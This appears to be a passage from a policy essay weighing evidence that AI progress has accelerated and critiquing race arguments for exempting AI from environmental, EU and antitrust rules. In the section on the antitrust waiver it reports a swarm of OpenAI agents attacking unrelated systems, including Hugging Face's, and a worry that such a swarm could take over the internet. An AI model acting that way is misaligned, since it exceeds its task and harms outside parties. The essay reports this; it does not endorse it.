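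AI's own record is a closer comparison, but it is very short. The research group Epoch AI dates one break in the trend of its capabilities index to April 2024, and other analysts have proposed another in late 2025 or early 2026. One or two breaks in about four years suggest a chance of perhaps 20% to 40% that a new one begins in any given year. If the starting probability is 20%, evidence that is five times as likely with a break as without one raises it to 56%. An exception is then justified if its benefit when there is a break is more than 0.8 times its harm when there isn't.

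The choice of starting point can therefore reverse the decision, so an official who relies on such a calculation should publish the starting point she used. The factor of five should be scrutinized too. If a company would announce an acceleration whether or not there was one, its announcement has a factor of one and is not evidence of an acceleration. Belief in the missile gap lasted as long as it did partly because the agencies making the forecasts had an interest in the answer.

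### Time horizons

The example of seven months and four months comes from a well-known chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the chart's measure, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

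A model's time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work alone. It also averages over very uneven performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

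METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or about 213 days. In *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov recorded that by February 2026 METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 was 122.6 days, or about four months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 100 to 149 days. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations two weeks later, so the exact figures are out of date, but the original estimate lies far outside that interval.

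The same journal shows how a short stretch of data can mislead. Between GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 394 minutes to 870 in 56 days, a doubling every 49 days. Yet Opus 4.6 was only 1.4 standard deviations above the long-run trend, which is ordinary scatter. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found the model slightly above the trend line on the 50% measure and on or slightly below it on the stricter 80% measure. Many people thought at the time that AI had just sped up, and Todd's alternative explanations for the new results included a one-off gain from a larger model. METR was also cautious, and Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that month that METR's confidence intervals were wide enough to be consistent with progress either speeding up or slowing down.

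METR then ran out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The chart therefore cannot show whether later models have kept to the earlier trend. The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models do worse on messier work. The time horizon is therefore good evidence about hacking but weak evidence about fields such as medicine.

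### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI avoids the ceiling by combining many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers need marks on a common scale. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a right answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. If a is 1, a model one unit stronger gets it right 73% of the time. The analyst chooses the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results at once, so new, harder tests can be added to the same scale.

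Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. A 40% acceleration would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

Both dates came from the data, so the problem that Quandt and Andrews studied applies to them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) handled this problem by testing predictions instead. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a "hyperbolic" curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. It measured how well each curve predicted the models of the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. A curve that bends to fit noise in past data does badly on this test.

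Three of Epoch's four measures had accelerated. The best predictions came from separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump in 2024 and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

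The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on. The measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may have been too little to detect a change in pace. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch warned that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

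The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's score for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google released in December 2024, has an interval of about 124 to 137. That range includes the score of every record-setting model without reasoning since May 2024.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. To say that progress has doubled in speed, an analyst needs a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree does on a thermometer. No such scale exists for AI. If a time horizon goes from one hour to two and then to four, progress has accelerated when measured in hours but kept a steady pace when measured in doublings.

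Lewis is right that an analyst can create or remove gradual acceleration by changing the scale of the vertical axis. A sudden break is more robust. If a line's slope doubles at a single date, the slope just after that date is still twice the slope just before it under any smooth change of scale. But data from a few scattered models a year seldom show whether a change was sudden or gradual.

### Anthropic in 2026

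Since releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has tested whether its own progress is accelerating. It uses the AECI, its version of Epoch's index, and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the estimates from two 2026 cards. Anthropic estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times the earlier rate in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the card for a smaller Haiku model.

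METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data and took no payment. They estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This interval excludes 1, a result the worked example lacked, but it accounts only for random variation in the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. If anyone chose October 2025 because the curve seemed to bend there, the interval is also too narrow.

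Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards, but that including the unreleased models rules this out. Including them does not rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 if the change began ten weeks later. dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern could be noise, because the error bars are very large.

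A different objection is that Anthropic was catching up. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at the two leading developers separately. OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company had one doubling, and the best models overall are not improving four times as fast as they did at first. Anthropic may have benefited from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

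Under the catch-up explanation, the break at Anthropic was real but had a different cause, and the cause matters for any forecast. A company that has caught up will continue at its new speed, but if AI systems are now speeding up the research that produces them, as the argument for an intelligence explosion predicts, the pace should keep rising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that non-AI factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

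Outsiders cannot judge most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's conclusion is still more credible than Anthropic's own, because METR saw that evidence and was free to disagree.

METR disagreed with Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too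 high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These estimates are too imprecise to show whether a figure is above or below two. A threshold of two therefore works only if someone has decided in advance what to do when the estimate is inconclusive.

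### Pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed a measure that does not depend on test questions. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and a model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures in November and suggested that developers use loss to set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits and not cross one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

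Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models since 2022. Until February 2026, the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, four years of progress at the old rate would take less than seven months.

A sevenfold change is far easier to detect than the change from seven months to four. But the break date was estimated as part of the fit, and only about nine months of data came after it. A new and much larger base model could cause a sudden drop that looks like a steeper slope in such a short series.

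The result also weakens the catch-up explanation, at least as a full account of 2026. Pretraining comes before reinforcement learning, so a late start with reasoning models could not have changed the slope of OpenAI's loss curve. Something else changed at OpenAI in early 2026, unless the loss turns out to have had only a one-time drop.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises them. Loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift it by changing the training data or the test format. And a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which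 may be the more dangerous route.

Kaplan's figures for older models support the first point.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

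GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, but scored 12 points lower. Someone tracking only prediction error (loss) would have missed the entire gain between the first and last of these Sonnets. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on loss as one measure among several but warn that developers could game it. They observe that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z came up, so its loss would make it look less capable than it was.

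Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the November model scored markedly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. That score strengthens the case that progress has sped up, but it could be the start of a steeper trend or another jump, and we can only tell which from the results of later models.

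The evidence that AI progress has accelerated since late 2025 is stronger than the worked example suggests, mainly because different measures at two companies point the same way. The size of the acceleration is much less certain, with estimates ranging from almost nothing to sevenfold depending on the company, the measure and the method. An official can reasonably conclude that AI is speeding up, but should not rely on any single figure to decide whether it is moving twice as fast.

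### The economic singularity

If AI were transforming the whole economy, the effects should eventually appear in economic statistics. The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which he first circulated in 2015. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which cheaper computing makes growth speed up without limit. That requires computers to replace other inputs easily. If they do, productivity growth should accelerate, owners of capital should take a rising share of national income, and computers and software should make up more and more of the capital stock.

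Capital's share had risen, as the theory predicts, but productivity growth had not accelerated. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, because even some of the trends that favoured it were too slow to bring it about for decades.

Nordhaus's data end before ChatGPT, so they cannot be used to judge whether AI has changed the economy since. His tests are still useful because they measure AI's economic effects rather than its exam results, but they are slow. Productivity may lag far behind the technology, as it did with electricity in factories, and AI could improve at twice its old pace for years before national accounts showed any effect. A government that wants an exception from tax or employment law on the grounds that AI has remade the economy should be able to show that the economy passes these tests. It would be unreasonable to require the same of an agency worried about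 a cyberattack next month.

### A faster pace and a failing rule

None of these tests can show that a particular rule has stopped working, because they measure models rather than the rule's effects. Even if AI progress doubled in speed, using a cloned voice to swindle a pensioner would still be fraud, and a bank would still have to explain why it refused a loan.

This also changes the earlier calculation, in which 36% was the probability that the pace had changed. If there is only an even chance that a faster pace would defeat the rule in question, the official should use 18%, the probability that the pace has changed and that the change defeats the rule. The benefit of an exception must then be more than 4.6 times its harm. An advocate who proves that the pace has changed has still not shown that the change defeats the rule.

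The way to find out whether a rule still works is to check it against the cases it was meant to cover. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In December, 机器之心 reports, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold would therefore miss some of the models that the bill's sponsors presumably had in mind. Legislators can see this by comparing the threshold with the compute those models used, and it would be just as true if AI progress had slowed down.

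## Speed as a reason to skip rules

When officials or companies ask for an exemption because AI is moving fast, they often mean that a competitor is moving fast. This is the race argument, that a rule should be set aside because obeying it would let a rival win. The argument does not depend on AI speeding up overall, since a country can also lose its lead when progress is slow.

### The race argument in four steps

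The argument needs each of these steps:

1. A rival is close behind, or already ahead.
2. The rule causes a delay long enough to affect who wins.
3. An exemption would preserve the lead or regain it.
4. The lead is worth more than what the rule protected.

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). A congressional commission on China had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI first. OpenAI has opposed limits on its use of copyrighted material by arguing that they would damage America's prospects against China. In an essay against AI safety regulation, Marc Andreessen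 called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*).

The best version of the argument starts from the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. In most industries, a company that loses two months can make them up later. But if better models help build their successors, a small lead could grow, and whoever held it might gain military and economic power that no later election or treaty could undo. Someone who cares about clean air and copyright can still accept this argument if she thinks a hostile government with much stronger AI could do away with all such protections at once.

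Anyone who wants to skip a rule for the sake of speed has to show how much delay the rule causes. Suppose a country leads by six months and makes developers test each model for two months before release. If developers must stop work while they wait, the rule shortens the lead with every model. If they can keep training the next model, customers get each model two months late but the research lead stays at six months. Similarly, a building permit that takes six months doesn't delay a builder who is waiting a year for a grid connection anyway, but it does if the permit is the last document missing.

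The four steps also leave out the premise of limits. A race against a permanent rival has no end point, so an exemption that lasts as long as the race may never expire.

### Whether there is a race

The argument for speed has some basis, because Chinese developers are close to their American competitors. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. Quartz (2026) reported that it approached the performance of the best American models at lower cost.

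Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, disputes that two countries are racing for dominance. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of such a race began as a fiction and in important respects remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and the strong version of the story is told almost only in the West. He does see a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites his conclusion and adds that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared. Many of the people who promote the story also profit from it. According to Transformer, technology companies have promoted it through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

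This objection is stronger against claims about China's intentions than against claims about its abilities. A Chinese developer that only wants to sell cheap models can still catch up, and the Chinese government could use those models later. But if the two closest competitors are both in California, exempting all American companies does not change which of them is ahead, and exempting only one decides a commercial contest rather than a geopolitical one.

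In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that an actual race encourages developers to cut corners, and that talk of a race is itself risky. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) describes one way such talk can do harm: people who think they are racing treat ethical considerations as "impediments" to remove.

The claim that a race leaves no time for rules can also speed up the race. Suppose two countries each require two months of testing before developers may begin the next model, and one country is four months ahead. The leader drops its requirement because the follower is close, and the follower cites this decision to drop its own. The gap is still four months, but now neither country requires testing. Something similar may have happened after American claims of a missile gap. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States,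 though historians disagree about how far the American build-up caused the Soviet one.

People who favour racing can answer that a rival already moving as fast as it can will not react to anything the leader says, so the leader would lose ground by keeping its test. Whether they are right depends on the rival. If it relaxes its own rules soon after the leader does, that suggests it is reacting to the leader.

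An agreement would spare the United States and China from having to guess what the other will do. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. If he is right, a government that insists on a permanent lead rules out the agreement that could end the race.

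A government's other decisions indicate how much it values its lead. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved customers in China its H200 chips, which are much more powerful than the H20, the best AI chip the company could sell there before. Defenders of such sales say that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, reply that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit. The defenders may be right about dependence, but a government willing to give up part of its lead for chip sales can hardly argue that it should give up none of it for clean air.

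David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This addresses the fear that rules will ruin AI companies, but not the argument that rules will lose them the race, because an industry can thrive and still fall behind its rivals.

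### Electricity for data centres

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His reasons included the power needed for "the next generation of technology". Three days later he told the World Economic Forum that he would use emergency declarations to let AI companies quickly build power plants for their data centres.

American electricity demand had hardly grown for about fifteen years, and data centres were helping to push it up again. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in late 2024 that data centres had used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. But a shortage forecast four years ahead leaves time for Congress to pass a law, so the claim that there was no time to legislate was much weaker than the claim that conditions were new.

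The remedy did not fit the problem very well either. The order's definition of energy covered coal, oil, gas, uranium and hydropower but left out wind and solar, even though the government's own statisticians expected solar panels and batteries to make up about four fifths of the generating capacity added in 2025. The administration argued that the grid needed sources that do not depend on the weather. That is a reason to build gas plants as well, but it does not justify denying solar farms the same faster permits.

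In April 2025 the Interior Department used the national energy emergency to shorten environmental reviews for energy projects on federal land. A full environmental impact statement, for which Congress allows two years, would take about 28 days, and a shorter assessment about 14. An early approval, for a uranium mine in Utah, took 11 days. The mine may eventually supply a reactor, but it has little to do with the immediate needs of data centres.

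The Energy Department used an older emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order a power plant to run during an emergency such as a sudden increase in demand. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the department can renew it. In April 2025 Trump told the department to issue these orders faster, citing the growth of AI data centres. In May, eight days before the J. H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to stay open. It then did the same for two oil and gas units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania.

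The Pennsylvania order was better justified than the Michigan one. PJM, which runs the regional grid, supported it and had warned that demand, largely from data centres, was outgrowing supply. In Michigan, the utility had already bought a gas plant to replace Campbell, and the head of the state's utility regulator said there was no emergency. The department based its first Michigan order on the risk of summer shortages, yet renewed it in August and again in November. Campbell's owner put the net cost at $80 million by the end of September 2025. Nobody can say how much AI benefited, because the plant's electricity goes to everyone on the grid.

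On the day it published the AI Action Plan, the White House told agencies to speed up reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and for the power lines and plants that serve them. It asked agencies to exempt more of these projects from detailed environmental review and to offer federal land. The policy did not depend on a declared emergency, so agencies had to use their ordinary powers to change the rules, and opponents could challenge those changes in the usual ways.

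Faster federal permits may not affect the AI race. Most American data centres stand on private land and need state and local permits and a grid connection, which can take years. Federal environmental review seldom holds up their construction.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

Waiting for a missing permit would have delayed xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk. In 2024, xAI built a data centre called Colossus in south Memphis in 122 days, by its own account. The local grid could not supply enough power right away, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers.

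Under the Clean Air Act, a company normally needs a permit before it installs turbines on this scale. The county health department treated xAI's turbines as temporary equipment, which it said could stay for less than a year without a permit. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines.

xAI applied for a permit in January 2025, and in July the county approved one for 15 turbines. Waiting for that permit would have cost about six months, longer than it took to build the data centre. For a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, that delay mattered. But the race with China gives little support to an exemption here, because if xAI had waited, the companies ahead of it would still have been American.

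The permit rule protected people in nearby neighbourhoods, which already had a good deal of industrial pollution. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and formaldehyde. If xAI had applied for a permit before running the turbines, the county could have required pollution controls and residents could have commented before they were exposed to the exhaust.

xAI did not have to persuade anyone that there was an emergency. It relied on an exception that officials had made for temporary equipment, and its opponents argued that the exception did not cover a power station on wheels. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency rejected the idea that turbines escape the permit rules because they are portable. By then xAI had been using turbines for well over a year.

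### The European Union's digital omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The part on AI would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. The proposal allowed a delay until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

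The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards for complying with the rules were not ready. Companies would have had to obey duties whose details nobody had settled, so the premise that the rules did not fit the situation was sound. Time was also short, largely because of delays by the European institutions. The bodies writing the standards had missed their deadlines, and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. By Sorell's reasoning about negligent emergencies, these delays weaken the Commission's excuse for hurrying, although they do not make the August deadline easier for companies to meet.

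The proposal also set aside a rule about how the Commission makes laws. Under an agreement quoted by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission must assess the impact of initiatives it expects to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, a Jacques Delors Centre paper, argues that the Commission presented the package as technical amendments to cut compliance costs, but proposed substantive changes without properly assessing their effects, which could include weaker protection of fundamental rights. The European Parliament agreed on its position on the AI part on March 26, 2026, and began talks with the member governments the same day. Negotiators planned the last session for April 28 because the delay would help only if it became law before August.

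The Commission might well have been able to justify the delay, since postponing a duty that companies don't yet know how to meet may do little harm. But a proper assessment would have compared the delay with narrower options, such as postponing only the duties that depended on missing standards.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) found maladministration in how the Commission prepared "urgent" legislation on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy. The decision does not cover the AI proposal, although the sustainability proposal is also called an omnibus. The Commission skipped impact assessments and public consultations for all three proposals, and gave its departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the sustainability proposal.

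The findings are still relevant to the AI proposal because they concern the Commission's general rules. Those rules allow derogations, or limited exceptions to a duty, in urgent cases, but do not define urgency. The Commission had claimed urgency on grounds as different as street protests and changes in its leadership's priorities. The Ombudsman concluded that almost any situation could count as urgent if the Commission's leaders decided that it was. She recommended that the Commission define urgency, record who requested and who granted each derogation, and explain its derogations publicly.

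In April 2026 the Commission listed what it would consider when deciding whether a proposal is urgent, including legal deadlines and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The latter is nearly circular, since it lets the Commission treat a proposal as urgent because politicians want it urgently. The Commission also promised to publish its evidence within three months of making an urgent proposal, but the groups that had complained pointed out that some urgent laws might pass before then. They also noted that the commissioner responsible for simplifying EU law grants the derogations, even for the commissioner's own proposals. The Ombudsman closed the cases in June 2026 but said that the Commission had not yet been clear enough about what it would do.

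### Company promises that depend on rivals

AI developers also apply the race argument to rules they wrote for themselves. Most leading developers publish a safety framework in which they promise to test models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards before going further. These promises were originally voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a clause that loosens a company's framework can also loosen its legal duty.

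| Framework | Trigger | What the company may then do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Another developer releases a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards" | Lower its own requirements | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Other developers do not "adopt similar protocols" | Decline to adopt some of its own protocols | The company; the clause names nobody |
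| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | It no longer believes it has "a significant lead" | End a delay that it had promised | The company, whose Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to its clause. It promised that before relaxing any safeguard, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which could prevent a downward spiral. If the rival abandons its safeguards and OpenAI weakens its own but keeps them stronger, the rival cannot cite OpenAI as a reason to go lower.

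Anthropic has widened the exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy with each major revision. In 2023 the company promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough in time, but said it might loosen this promise in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. The 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the general promise to pause with commitments that depend on competitors. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

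Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. This version of the race argument, made in the name of safety, is plausible, but it assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces danger by more than its models add, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. The policy concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Writing an exception before anyone needs it is good practice, because outsiders can read the conditions in advance. However, Anthropic removed its promise to pause in all but two cases, rather than adding an exception to it.

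Anthropic has made two commitments to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. It will delay such a model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic and a careless rival are both about three months from a highly capable model, although this is the kind of race that most worries people who fear corner-cutting. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its discretion.

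Uncertainty also makes Anthropic less likely to delay. It has promised to wait only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close, and it will rarely have that evidence because developers keep their best unreleased models secret. Anthropic admits that it will often have to use its best judgment. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether its decisions were right.

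Under the policy, Anthropic will also make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. Rivals can raise one another's standards as well as lower them. The companies wouldn't need any of these clauses if they could agree on a common standard and check that everyone kept to it.

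### The antitrust waiver

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back a product, because these can harm customers. In 2026 AI companies therefore became involved in a dispute over an exception that would help them slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some belonging to Hugging Face. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of its employees. He also proposed that companies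 in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and said such agreements would in some cases need government support.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before beginning. Four days after the essay, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three companies had already been in contact for several weeks.

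On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company under its new name) on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and that they had done so largely on September 12, when the heads of the other three publicly responded favourably to Amodei's essay. They argued that a slower pace would make their subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an exemption. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs must plead facts suggesting one, and that competitors behaving alike is not enough. Four executives praising the same idea on the same day is suggestive, but their posts did not specify which models they would delay, or for how long.

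Few people in Washington supported a waiver. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration suspected that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition, according to a later Law360 report, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

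Critics of the industry were just as suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead. This is a good reason not to let that company decide how fast AI is developed, but it doesn't settle whether development is moving too fast.

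Whether existing rules fit depends on what the companies want to do. If they want to talk about safety, they may not need an antitrust exception. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argued in March that policymakers already had the tools to permit such work. One is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. ProMarket notes that the process can be quick, and that the department issued several of these letters during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could cooperate. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, makes a similar case in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts on a panel the Chamber consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from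 the agencies would help. One of them warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

An agreement to slow down is much harder to fit within existing law. Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause earlier in the year, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could agree not to compete on price because such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. One of the Chamber's experts thought that this case might stop agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. A business review letter would not remove the risk either, because it states what the Justice Department plans to do but does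 not stop customers from suing, as they did in September.

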